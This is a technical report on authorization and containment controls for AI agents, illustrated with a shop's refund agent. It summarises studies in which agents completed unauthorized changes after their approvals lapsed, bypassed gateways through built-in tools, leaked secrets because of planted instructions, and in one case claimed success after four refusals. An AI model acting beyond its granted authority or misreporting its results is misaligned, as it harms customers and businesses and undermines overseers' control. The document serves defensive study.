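*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five cases, an approval remained in force after something relevant had changed. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that had been rewritten since the user approved it. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the approval didn't cover what the product did, such as running a command with arguments that the user hadn't been shown. Santos-Grueiro also found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands SDK, a toolkit for coding agents,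 run approved calls without checking whether the approval is still valid.

Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority in the same atomic step as the change. At that moment, at least one approval must still be valid, cover exactly this change, and rest on facts that are still true. If these conditions are checked separately, different approvals can satisfy them. Suppose a supervisor approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the supervisor approves the same change again but later withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still valid, and the withdrawn one names the current version. A check that took validity from the first and the version from the second would allow a change that nobody currently approves.

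If approvals and orders are in different services, the order service can't lock both. The approval service can instead issue a single-use, time-limited reservation for the exact refund, and the order service uses up the reservation as it records the refund. But a reservation may remain usable until it expires, even if the supervisor has withdrawn the approval, so a short expiry time is safer.

In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the system prompt told agents to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. The conditions then changed during the task. When agents weren't notified, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. A timely notice reduced these counts to one and zero. Given a tool for checking the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol usually used it and made only two unauthorized changes, but Sonnet still made 22.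 Notices are worth sending, but they can't help if the conditions change after the agent's last step. When the service checked authority as part of the write, it blocked every unauthorized change, as it must by design.

A late check can also be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checking whether a record has changed and checking whether the relevant facts have. If a colleague adds a note to order 1042, its version number changes, but the customer is still owed the refund. The order service should check the price, the earlier refunds and the approval, rather than refuse just because the version number has changed.

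*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) points out that an agent recovering from a failure can switch tools and reach the same operation by another route, so it recommends repeating the check immediately before each sensitive operation, at a point common to all routes. For refunds, that point is again the order service.

A call that seems to have failed may have succeeded, because a service can complete a refund and then lose the connection before replying. If the harness tries again, the customer could be paid twice. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the harness repeats a request. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining agent security controls, the service marks the key as used in an atomic step before the operation takes effect. The order service could do this together with the refund, so that a repeated request with the same key doesn't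 pay the customer again.

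## Making sure no route skips the check

The shop's gateway can check only the calls that reach it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports tests with two agent products that kept their built-in shell, file and web tools alongside an external gateway. In those tests, the model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

A check's coverage is also easy to overestimate. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' calls in its kernel, the core that controls access to files and the network. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system passed through a check. A recount in July 2026 found 59 paths, of which 43 had a check, and the author withdrew the claim.

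### Three ways to close the bypass

Kodathala's aiAuthZ is a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent. It verifies a signature on each user's message, then checks the agent's tool calls against that user's permissions. Kodathala proposes three measures to stop agents from bypassing it.

The weakest is a configuration check. A small program reads the configuration files of common agent products and reports an error if the gateway appears alongside built-in tools that do the same jobs. Kodathala advises running it automatically as part of software development, not just at setup, because someone could later switch a built-in tool back on. The check doesn't remove the overlapping tools, and it can't detect tools that aren't listed in the files it reads.

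A stronger measure is to deny the agent access to the host machine's files and put it on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. A built-in tool can still run there, but it can't reach an outside service directly.

The strongest safeguard is a credential broker, a component that holds the credentials and adds them to requests on the agent's behalf. In aiAuthZ, the gateway is also the broker. The agent refers to a credential by a placeholder. The gateway substitutes the real credential only after authorizing the call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no credential to present.

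Kodathala's tests mostly concern the gateway's decisions, not these three measures. Fifteen models faced eight attack scenarios, and the gateway blocked every dangerous call they made. Kodathala acknowledges that this was expected, because the policy forbade those tools. In a live test over MCP, the gateway blocked all four dangerous calls that a model attempted. In another, with the agent software OpenClaw, it refused a shell command for a user who wasn't allowed to run one. The configuration check passed a safe setup and failed one with overlapping tools.

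All 58 unit tests, which check individual parts of the code, also passed. But Kodathala reports no experiment in which an agent tried to leave the locked network or extract a credential from the broker, so the case for those two measures rests on their design.

### Wrapping tools and confining the process

A developer can wrap a tool, which means changing its code so that a gate must approve an action before the tool performs it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, built such a gate, called SoundGate, after finding that approval steps in popular agent frameworks don't reliably stop an agent. In five of the six frameworks tested, while one action waited for a person's approval, another action from the same step could go ahead, so rejecting it afterwards came too late. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models, and in none of 1,200 runs with SoundGate.

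The wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but developers have to find every tool that needs it. If they miss one, it runs without a check and gives no error. If the operating system confines the whole process so that it can contact only the gate, the forgotten tool fails with an error the first time it tries to connect elsewhere, so somebody will probably notice and fix it.

Khan compares several ways to make sure that actions go through the gate:

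| Method | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapping each tool by convention | Tools that developers remembered to wrap | Tools they forgot |
| A program that scans the code for unwrapped calls | Direct calls to functions known to have outside effects | Calls chosen while the program runs, and code inside other companies' packages |
| A private network that contains only the gate | All network traffic from the process | Files, local connections between programs, and shared memory |
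| A kernel filter that allows connections only to the gate | Network connections and messages to other addresses | The same local channels |
| Kernel limits on files and local channels | File writes, local connections and shared memory | Any channel that the limits leave out |

Khan tested the private network by running agents from five frameworks on it. SoundGate still worked, and the kernel blocked an unwrapped tool's attempt to connect elsewhere. The agents followed scripts, so they didn't need to contact a model provider. Most real agents do need to, so they need a way to reach the provider from inside the private network. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how its workflow agents send model requests through a separate proxy, a program that passes requests on. The proxy holds the provider's token, so the agent needs neither the token nor open internet access.

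An agent can also have effects without using the network, for example through the nightly job's file. Khan tested a file write, a local connection and shared memory. All three worked for an unconfined tool and failed for a confined one. A more precise rule let the tool write only in its own working folder.

If a wrapper can't reach the gate, it has to refuse the action, because otherwise actions could skip the check during an outage. This means an outage also stops legitimate refunds. In normal use, the gate adds little delay. In 20 simulated retail customer service conversations, SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change and allowed all 20 legitimate changes.

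### What a network filter can see

Silverlock's Agent Access Model has a check in the harness and another in the network. The harness can distinguish a read from an update and limit a call's arguments, but only for tools that go through it. The network check covers every connection routed through it, including those made by programs that a tool starts. It can usually identify the destination and protocol, but not what the request will do.

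Encryption prevents a network filter from seeing what a request does. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) points out that installing a software package and sending data to an attacker can both appear as a connection to some address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. In the shop, reading order 1042 and deleting it would both appear as a connection to the order service, so a network filter could only block both or allow both.

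To distinguish them, the shop needs a trusted proxy that decrypts each request, applies rules to its contents and then forwards it. The proxy could enforce the HTTP tool's request allowlist, which would then also apply to scripts that don't use the tool. Without the proxy, the shop can still limit destinations, but the harness or the order service has to check the operation.

The two layers are useful together because a bug in the harness wouldn't open the network, and a mistake in the network rules wouldn't give the agent a new tool. In Silverlock's example of the nightly accounts agent, the harness rejects the planted request to contact vendor support, and the network would block the agent if it tried to connect there directly. But both layers depend on the same record of what the task may do, so Silverlock requires them to refuse requests when that record is unavailable.

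*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a similar pairing for Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers. A gateway checks tool calls and their arguments, and a network policy limits where the agents' containers can connect.

### Checking system calls

A program uses a system call to ask the kernel to open a file, start another program or make a connection. Checking system calls therefore covers actions that don't show up in a tool's name or arguments. In one of Joos and Pradel's tests, a tool meant to validate a code change also tried to delete a system file. The tool call looked harmless, but the deletion still needed a system call.

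Their system, AgentBouncer, protects coding agents. The kernel holds each relevant system call until AgentBouncer allows or denies it:

1. If the model has already decided the same request during this task, AgentBouncer reuses the decision.
2. Otherwise it consults a fixed list of 60 rules for routine actions, such as running standard system programs.
3. It then looks for an earlier permission that covers a whole folder or group of web addresses.
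4. If nothing applies, a model judges whether the action is safe and whether the task needs it.

Network traffic has to go through a decrypting proxy so that the model can judge the full web address and contents of each request. A denied call returns a permission error, and the tool can often continue without that call.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of attacking a coding agent, for a total of 340 attacks. They measured ordinary task completion separately, without attacks. With GPT-5.6 Luna as both the agent and the judge, the results were:

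| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| Fixed rules only | 0% | 8.24% |
| Fixed rules and a model for uncertain cases | 10.59% | 72.94% |

With the model, AgentBouncer caused 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. Checking before the action also mattered. An earlier system that watched events and stopped the process afterwards let 33.82% of attacks succeed. In 24 attacks, the full damage had already happened by the time it intervened.

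The model made only 7.8 of the 28,167 decisions in an average task, but each one took 3.3 seconds. The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60, which is 79% longer, and the cost of model use rose by 38%. The model's decisions account for about 26 of the 48 extra seconds (7.8 × 3.3), so intercepting the calls probably takes time too.

Using a model also made the check less strict. Most of the 36 successful attacks involved actions that didn't look clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Two succeeded because AgentBouncer had reused an earlier permission too broadly. Planted text can also reach the judging model through the task description. Attacks made this way succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for other attacks.

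The fixed rules were far too strict for coding, mainly because they stopped the agent from saving its changes. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough when the work follows a known pattern. The support agent needs only a few files and services, so the shop can probably do without the judging model and its delays.

*Kairos* (2026) gets similar coverage by running the agent in a small virtual machine. The agent can reach the working folder, the network and the user only through a monitor, so its tool calls and the scripts it writes go through the same check.

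### Keeping credentials off the agent's machine

Code that an agent writes can use any files, credentials and network connections available in its environment, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*. Keeping a key out of the model's input doesn't protect it if a script can read it from a file. A broker removes the key from that environment.

Docker's sandboxes can keep real credentials from the agent, which sees only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". A proxy outside the sandbox checks whether the request matches a declared service and, if it does, adds the real credential. In the hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a vault holds the tokens for outside services that agents use through MCP. A proxy identifies the session, fetches the right token and makes the call, so even the harness never receives the token.

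The shop's harness already adds the backend credential to requests, but the credential is still on the agent's machine. Moving it to a broker would fix that. The broker would have to check the operation as well as the destination, or the $2,400 refund would still go through.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a broker made by their employer, Corvic, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). The broker let a program make an authenticated request to GitHub without having the credential. The researchers found no credential in the program's settings, the request it had prepared or the file locations they searched. The broker also didn't send the credential to the other sites they tried. All 16 checks came out as expected, but they didn't include redirects or an attack on a permitted site.

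A separate connection failed because the broker put the credential in the wrong part of the request, though nothing leaked. A broker therefore needs testing with every service it supports.

Kenney and colleagues also used their own judgement to score the risks before and after adding a broker, on a scale up to 25. The risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a broker doesn't narrow a token. Anthropic warns against relying on narrow tokens alone, because that assumes a capable model won't find a harmful use for a limited token. The shop should use both a broker and a narrow credential.

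*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that gives the agent a narrow action instead of general use of a key. For the shop, that action could be "look up the stock of one product", with the broker building the request. The agent could use that action but couldn't copy it to another machine. The paper presents a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

### The support agent's four routes

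Suppose the shop applies these measures to the machine that runs the support agent's harness and tools. The billing sub-agent runs on another machine, and the nightly job runs on an old server. The job's file is on a drive that the support agent's machine can also write to.

| Route to a refund | Configuration check | Network with the gateway as its only exit | Credential broker |
|---|---|---|---|
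| Refund tool | Keeps the route, as intended | Keeps it, but the gateway checks its requests | Keeps it, with the credential moved to the broker |
| HTTP tool | Reports it if the check recognizes the tool. Staff still have to remove it | Removes the direct route. The gateway must also refuse refunds sent through it | Removes it if the broker never adds the backend credential to a refund |
| Billing sub-agent | Misses it | Leaves it open unless the gateway blocks the handover | Leaves it open, because the sub-agent has its own credential |
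| Nightly job | Misses it | Leaves it open, because writing to the drive needs no request through the gateway | Leaves it open, because the job has its own credential |

Together, the three measures reliably close only one of the three unwanted routes. To cover the billing sub-agent, the shop has to put the sub-agent's machine behind the same gateway and move its credential to the broker. For the nightly job, the shop should disconnect the shared drive from the agent's machine. The tool that adds refunds to the file can then submit each line through the gateway, which checks the customer and the amount.

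The shop still needs the cap in the order service, as the placement rule recommends. That cap can't stop the HTTP tool from sending customers' names and addresses to an outside site, but the network limit can if the gateway refuses unknown destinations.

### What the measures leave open

A broker holds many credentials in one place, which makes it an attractive target. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 break-in at Hugging Face that involved secrets stored for hosted applications, after which the company advised affected users to replace their credentials. The broker's code may also be a weak point. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that established isolation software held up while the company's custom proxy failed. The shop should keep its broker small and use well-tested components where it can.

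Someone who takes over the agent can still send requests to the broker. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, the proxy therefore limits the destination, size and rate of requests. GitHub notes that an agent without secrets could still flood a project with pointless messages. Its system holds the agent's changes until the run ends, then checks their type, number and content. For example, a workflow might allow at most three proposed code changes per run.

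A permitted service can also do more than the allowlist's author intended. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, needs Anthropic's API, so its network rules allowed access to it. But the API can also store files in other customers' accounts, and outside researchers showed that a user's data could leak that way. Anthropic now recommends treating permission for a domain as permission for every function the domain offers. Its proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. The shop should similarly check whether the parcel company's site accepts messages or uploads before allowing the agent to use it.

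Silverlock warns that a remote MCP server has its own access and network exits. The shop's network rules apply to requests sent to that server but not to what the server does next, so the server needs its own rows in the permission map.

A broker keeps credentials off the agent's machine only if nobody has left copies there. An audit in *Caging the Agents* found credentials in startup files, configuration files and project folders. GitHub covers selected files on the host with empty ones so that its agents can't read the originals. The shop should also search for old copies and replace any credential it finds.

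If a copy of the backend credential is forgotten, the HTTP tool could use it to skip the check, but only if the agent's machine can still connect directly to the order service. The network limit blocks that connection. As a second barrier, the order service can accept the backend credential only from the website's own servers.

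## Testing the map and keeping it accurate

The shop now has a gateway, a credential broker and a cap in the order service, and its map lists the requests each should stop. Staff can check those entries by sending the requests themselves.

### Four tests for each route

Every route needs at least four tests:

1. A permitted call, ideally right at the limit, which should succeed.
2. A forbidden call that differs from the permitted one in a single value.
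3. A call as the wrong user, such as a refund on somebody else's order.
4. A permitted call made while the enforcement point is unavailable, which should fail.

In these tests, a program rather than the model sends each request to the service with the agent's credential, so the result doesn't depend on what the model chooses to do. *guardscope* (2026) uses a similar method to measure which actions an agent system checks. It replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness without a language model, so every run makes the same calls.

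Calling the service directly also prevents one check from hiding a fault in another. If staff ask the refund tool for $100.01, the tool's own code refuses, so the request doesn't test the cap in the order service. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, includes tests that call the target service directly. A client without a certificate couldn't connect. A client with a valid certificate but without the broker's credential connected, but the service refused its request. Different checks produced these two refusals, so the map's evidence column should name the component that refused.

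A refusal can also come from a mistake in the test, such as a misspelled field. Mellafe Zuvic's test of ScopeGate ruled this out because the same payout went through without the check. The shop's tests use the permitted call to rule out such mistakes.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a harness that runs policy checks written in ordinary code. If a check crashes, the harness records the error and allows the call, so that a bug in the check doesn't block legitimate work. That may be acceptable for looking up stock, but an outage would remove the cap on refunds.

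### The refund tests

Staff can run the tests on a copy of the order service with invented customers and no connection to a bank. Suppose Ana placed order T1 for $150, and Ben placed T2 for $150 and T3 for $400. T3 is in dispute. Each test starts with no earlier refunds. The shop has made the changes proposed so far, and the refund tool's token names the signed-in customer.

| Route | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Wrong user | Enforcement point unavailable |
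|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool's credential | $100 on T1 for Ana: paid | $100.01 on T1 for Ana: refused | $10 on T2 for Ana: refused | $10 on T1 while the order service can't read earlier refunds: refused |
| HTTP tool | No refunds. A stock lookup succeeds | $10 on T1 from Ana's chat: refused | $10 on T2 from Ana's chat: refused | Stock lookup with the gateway off: fails |
| Billing sub-agent's credential | $250 on T3 from Ben's chat: paid | $250.01 on T3 from Ben's chat: refused | $10 on T3 from Ana's chat: **paid** | $10 on T3 while the order service can't read disputes: refused |
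| Nightly job | $100 on T1 from Ana's chat: paid overnight | $100.01 on T1 from Ana's chat: refused | $10 on T2 from Ana's chat: refused | $10 on T1 with the gateway off: never reaches the job's file |

The entry in bold is correct, because the map lets the billing sub-agent refund any disputed order. But the shop probably doesn't want Ana's chat to trigger a refund on Ben's order, and staff may not notice this until they write the test. *KedgeFlow* reports the same limit. Under a deliberately permissive policy, an unwanted action received valid authority and went ahead. Tests can confirm that the system matches the map, but staff still have to decide whether the map allows the right things.

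Staff should also try a $60 refund through the refund tool followed by another $60 through the nightly job, then two $60 refunds at the same moment. Only one refund in each pair should go through. The order service should refuse the backend credential when staff send it from the agent's machine.

The copy may have different settings from the live service. Staff can repeat some of the tests on the live service with their own orders, so a failed check would do little harm.

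The search for routes has to come before the tests, because passing every test proves nothing about a route that isn't in the map. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) reports that all 220 attempts at direct access were handled correctly, but it claims there is no bypass only for operations where every reachable route to the same effect is listed and checked. Its tests also found 11 bypasses, all on routes outside that claim.

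### Counting what remains possible

Ordinary use rarely reveals a missing check, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned. It may also never produce the timeouts or simultaneous requests that expose a faulty one. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should count the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as those that occur.

They write the requirement as:

**α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧**

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of all effects they allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits.

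In the example, a user allows an agent to send a certain summary to Alice, but the system gives the mail service a general permission to send mail. A message to Bob is then possible but not permitted, so the requirement fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. For the shop, the possible effects are the agent's effective authority, and the permitted effects are those the shop meant to allow. The number to report is how many effects are possible but not permitted.

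Zhou and Zhang also propose separate counts of unauthorized requests that the controls block, unauthorized requests that take effect, and permitted plans that the controls reject. They suggest changing the conditions during a test, for example by withdrawing permission while several agents retry the same operation. Their paper is a survey, and it proposes this benchmark without reporting results.

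*OverAct* (2026) measures only observed behaviour. It compares the tools an agent calls with the fewest it needs, for example when a user asks a banking agent only for a balance. In more than 90,000 runs with seven models, unnecessary calls were widespread. This method shows how often agents make unnecessary calls, but it can't detect a permission that no run used. Counting possible effects can, but it doesn't show how likely each effect is. The shop could use the count to find routes it should close, and observed behaviour to decide which to close first.

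### When two good controls leave a gap

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested what happens when a system combines several controls. Their coding agent ran Gemma 4 and had five tools, for listing, reading and writing files, running shell commands and sending HTTP requests. In the attack tasks, text the agent read contained instructions to leak an invented secret or change a protected file. The researchers judged harm from the files and the messages that arrived, not from the controls' logs.

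They compared five configurations:

- **B0:** no controls.
- **B1:** a guard that checks each proposed call, including its destination but not the content it sends.
- **B2:** a sandbox with no network access and with protected files set to read-only.
- **B3:** the guard and the sandbox, plus a mediator outside the sandbox that sends the requests the guard approves.
- **B4:** the same as B3, but the mediator also refuses any request that contains a complete line from a registered sensitive file.

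A pilot had 110 runs and an expanded set had 300:

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Harmless tasks completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, expanded set | Harmless tasks completed, expanded set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| B1 | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| B2 | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| B3 | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
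| B4 | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all the harm the researchers could observe, but every harmless task that needed the network failed. The mediator made those tasks work again but also let secrets leak, because the guard had approved the destination without checking the content. The text check in B4 stopped some of these leaks but missed two, both from the same task.

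The shop's gateway could have this weakness if it approves requests to the parcel company based only on their destination. To test for this, the shop can put an invented home address in a permitted tracking request, send the request through the gateway to a test server standing in for the parcel company, and check that the address never arrives.

Stricter content rules can also block harmless content. In a smaller experiment, a rule that accepted only the exact text of a public status message blocked both leaks, but it also blocked both harmless reports because their line breaks were written differently. A version that tolerated such differences blocked only the two leaks. Under the exact rule, the agent claimed after all four refusals that it had published the report. A tester should therefore check the order and payment records after each call and never rely on the agent's reply.

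Singh and Srinivasa also tested two products, the guard SafeAgents and the sandbox OpenShell, in 80 runs. Twelve runs had no valid result because the guard's judging model failed. With both products and a mediator, 2 of the 7 valid attack runs were harmful. If the other five attack runs in this setup, which were unscored, were harmful too, the total would be 7 of 12.

These numbers are too small to rank the configurations. The researchers used one model and their own attacks, which didn't adapt to the controls, and ran each task only twice per configuration. Half of the pilot's attack runs did no harm even without controls. If the runs were independent, zero harmful runs in 14 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence:

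**1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19**

For zero in 36, the limit is about 8%. In a separate study of 72 runs, a later check found three leaks that the original detector had missed, which raised the guard's leak count from 2 of 6 attack runs to 4 of 6. The central finding doesn't depend on a large sample, because a single delivered secret proves that approving a destination doesn't make the content safe.

### Measures for judging a map

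A good map predicts test results correctly, and the controls it describes should stop forbidden operations without getting in the way of legitimate ones.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of tests whose result matched the map |
| Coverage | Share of known routes with all four tests, and the number of cells still marked "unknown" |
| Excess authority | Operations the agent can cause that the shop didn't mean to allow |
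| False denials | Share of legitimate requests that a check refuses |
| User burden | Approval requests and other interruptions per completed task |
| Delay | Extra time per call and per task |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that studies almost always leave out false denials. A gateway that refused everything would get a perfect score for stopping attacks, so the shop should measure attacks and false denials on the same set of realistic tasks. In the B2 results, for example, there was no harm, but half the harmless tasks were lost.

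The share of requests that people approve is also worth tracking as a measure of user burden. According to Silverlock, an approval that people always give doesn't count as a control. If supervisors approve 99% of refund requests, the shop may be able to drop most of the prompts and save supervisors' attention for unusual cases.

Permission checks take longer when they depend on more information. The review estimates that a simple check takes microseconds, while one based on the task, the delegation and the source of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, 100 calls would add ten seconds to a task. Skipping the check for minor calls or reusing old decisions would save time, but an attacker could exploit either shortcut, according to the review.

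### What makes a map go stale

An accurate map can become wrong even if no one at the shop changes anything. For example, the operator of an outside MCP server can add or change a tool. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 32.5% of the initial tools on the servers it studied had changed by the latest versions, and another 22.1% were gone.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry, which lists 21,643 servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or address. A total of 370 servers had moved to a different host but kept their registered names. Most of these moves were surely routine, but the protocol doesn't notify a server's existing clients when it moves. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show whether a server has added a refund tool.

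Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found slower change. Over 30 days, 11.9% of registry entries changed, and only 3.3% changed their description. The rates differ partly because Kraishan counted only servers with several versions and covered almost a year. Bharti also tested whether an auditor could save work by rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past. This caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends storing a hash (a short code computed from the text) for each entry and rechecking the entry when its hash changes, as well as periodically checking every entry to catch new ones.

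The shop can do the same with the tool list each server returns. A hash still won't reveal that a tool has started forwarding data to another company if the tool's name and arguments stay the same. To catch that, Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing the code, the developer's description and the observed network traffic from one version to the next.

Tokens can become broader too. A permission to "change orders" may cover a new API endpoint (an address where the service accepts a certain kind of request) as soon as the service adds it. An agent that inherits access from the employee who created it may keep that access after the employee changes roles, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), which reports data from the security company Nudge Security. OAuth grants also stay in place until someone revokes them.

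Sub-agents are easy to miss because an agent may start them in the middle of a task. As a possible remedy, the review describes tying each credential to a fingerprint of the agent's configuration, including its model, system prompt and tools. If any of these changes, the credential stops working until someone authorizes the new configuration.

Companies forget about pilot projects. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports figures from Arrakis Security, a vendor that examined thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of these dormant agents with an unsigned web request. Some of the dormant agents run only once every three months, so an agent that hasn't run in 60 days may still be needed.

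### The gap between approved and actual access

The password company 1Password surveyed 1,000 employees of US firms with at least 250 staff in May and June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half were developers. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that agents reached unapproved data at 41% of the organizations. Across every type of data in the survey, agents could reach roughly twice as much as their companies had approved. Among the developers, 40% gave agents access that continued after the task ended.

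The survey comes from 1Password, which sells products that control such access. Its figures are employees' answers, not measurements of what agents can reach. In the same survey, 71% said they could not fully see which agents use which credentials, and Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about agents' access. The doubling is therefore best read as a sign that many technical staff believe their agents have too much access. With a tested map, a company could count what its agents can reach instead of guessing.

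Only the person responsible for a row is likely to keep it up to date. Jason Meller of 1Password argues in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that whoever authorized an agent's access should answer for what the agent does with it. The shop could record in each row who authorized the access.

### When to review the map

A review after each of these events would catch most of the changes described above:

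| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| An MCP server's tool list, version or host changes | Every row that uses the server |
| A credential gains a scope, or its owner changes roles | Every row that uses the credential |
| A service adds an operation or endpoint | Which existing credentials it accepts |
| Someone adds an agent, sub-agent or scheduled job | All routes to the operations that matter most |
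| An update changes the harness, gateway or network rules | The four tests for each affected route |
| A pilot ends or an employee leaves | Whether the old credentials still work |
| The logs contain an operation that isn't in the map | How the agent reached it |

Programs such as Kodathala's configuration check can detect some of these events. People will miss others, so the shop should also repeat the whole search on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. A new model alone doesn't require new tests, since the tests never used the old one, but the product update that brings it often adds new tools too.

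### Comparing the map with the logs

Silverlock's design lists fields for an activity log, and most of them match a column of the map. The shop would have to add the names of the tool and the credential.

| Map column | Log fields |
|---|---|
| Operation and route | Operation, tool, the agent or program making the call, and an ID that links all records of one call |
| Resource | Resource or destination, the scope requested and the scope actually used |
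| Caller | The person who started the task, and the task itself |
| Credential | The credential's name, never its value |
| Permitted action and conditions | The policy's decision and the version of the rules in force |
| Enforcement point | The component that decided, and the outcome |

Staff can then look for places where the logs and the map disagree. A logged operation with no row suggests that the map is missing a route. If a call was allowed but its row forbids it, the row's condition is probably wrong or a check is broken.

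A call that bypasses every check leaves no decision in the log, so *guardscope* compares the logged decisions with the operating system kernel's separate record of what the agent did. The shop can similarly compare the order service's list of refunds with the gateway's log. If a refund made with one of the agent's credentials is missing from the gateway's log, the request bypassed the gateway.

Logs also have gaps. Silverlock mentions encrypted traffic, activity outside the monitored boundary and logging failures. Logs may also contain customers' personal data, so the shop should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. It rarely needs to store whole prompts or replies.

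### Cloudflare's grant review loop

The logs can also show that a permission is too broad or too narrow. In Silverlock's design for Cloudflare, the Grant Review Loop proposes removing a permission if an agent completes many tasks without using it. If the same request keeps being refused in tasks that fail, and both the task's definition and the resource's owner support the request, the loop proposes allowing it. The policy's owner decides whether to accept each proposal, and any change applies only to future tasks.

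Repeated denials alone don't justify wider access, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Suppose the shop's log contains 400 refused refunds above $100 in one month. Some might come from customers with broken lamps, and others from one person trying different stories. Staff can check how many of those customers later received the refund from a supervisor. The cap may be too low if nearly all of them did, but it is working as intended if few did.

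The owner should ask what an unused permission is for before removing it. The agent may need it only when the order service recovers from an outage, which might happen once a year.

### A checklist before deployment

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* ends its discussion of testing with eight questions to answer before deploying an agent. Six of them concern the map, and each answer should come with evidence such as a policy, a log excerpt or a test result:

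1. Can the system trace every consequential call to a named person, without someone piecing the chain together by hand?
2. Can a reviewer read what each sub-agent may do, and is it less than its parent may do?
3. After the agent reads untrusted text, does a change, message or payment have to pass a check that a read alone would not?
4. Does revoking a task stop calls that are already waiting or under way?
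5. Does any permission depend on the model being truthful about its purpose?
6. Could two permitted tools together disclose more than the task needs, and does anything limit the combination?

According to the review, most deployments can't yet answer the last two questions satisfactorily. The shop can start on question 5 by marking every condition whose input the model supplies. For question 6, it can pair each row that reads customer data with each row that sends data outside the shop, and test whether an invented customer's details can get from the first to the second.
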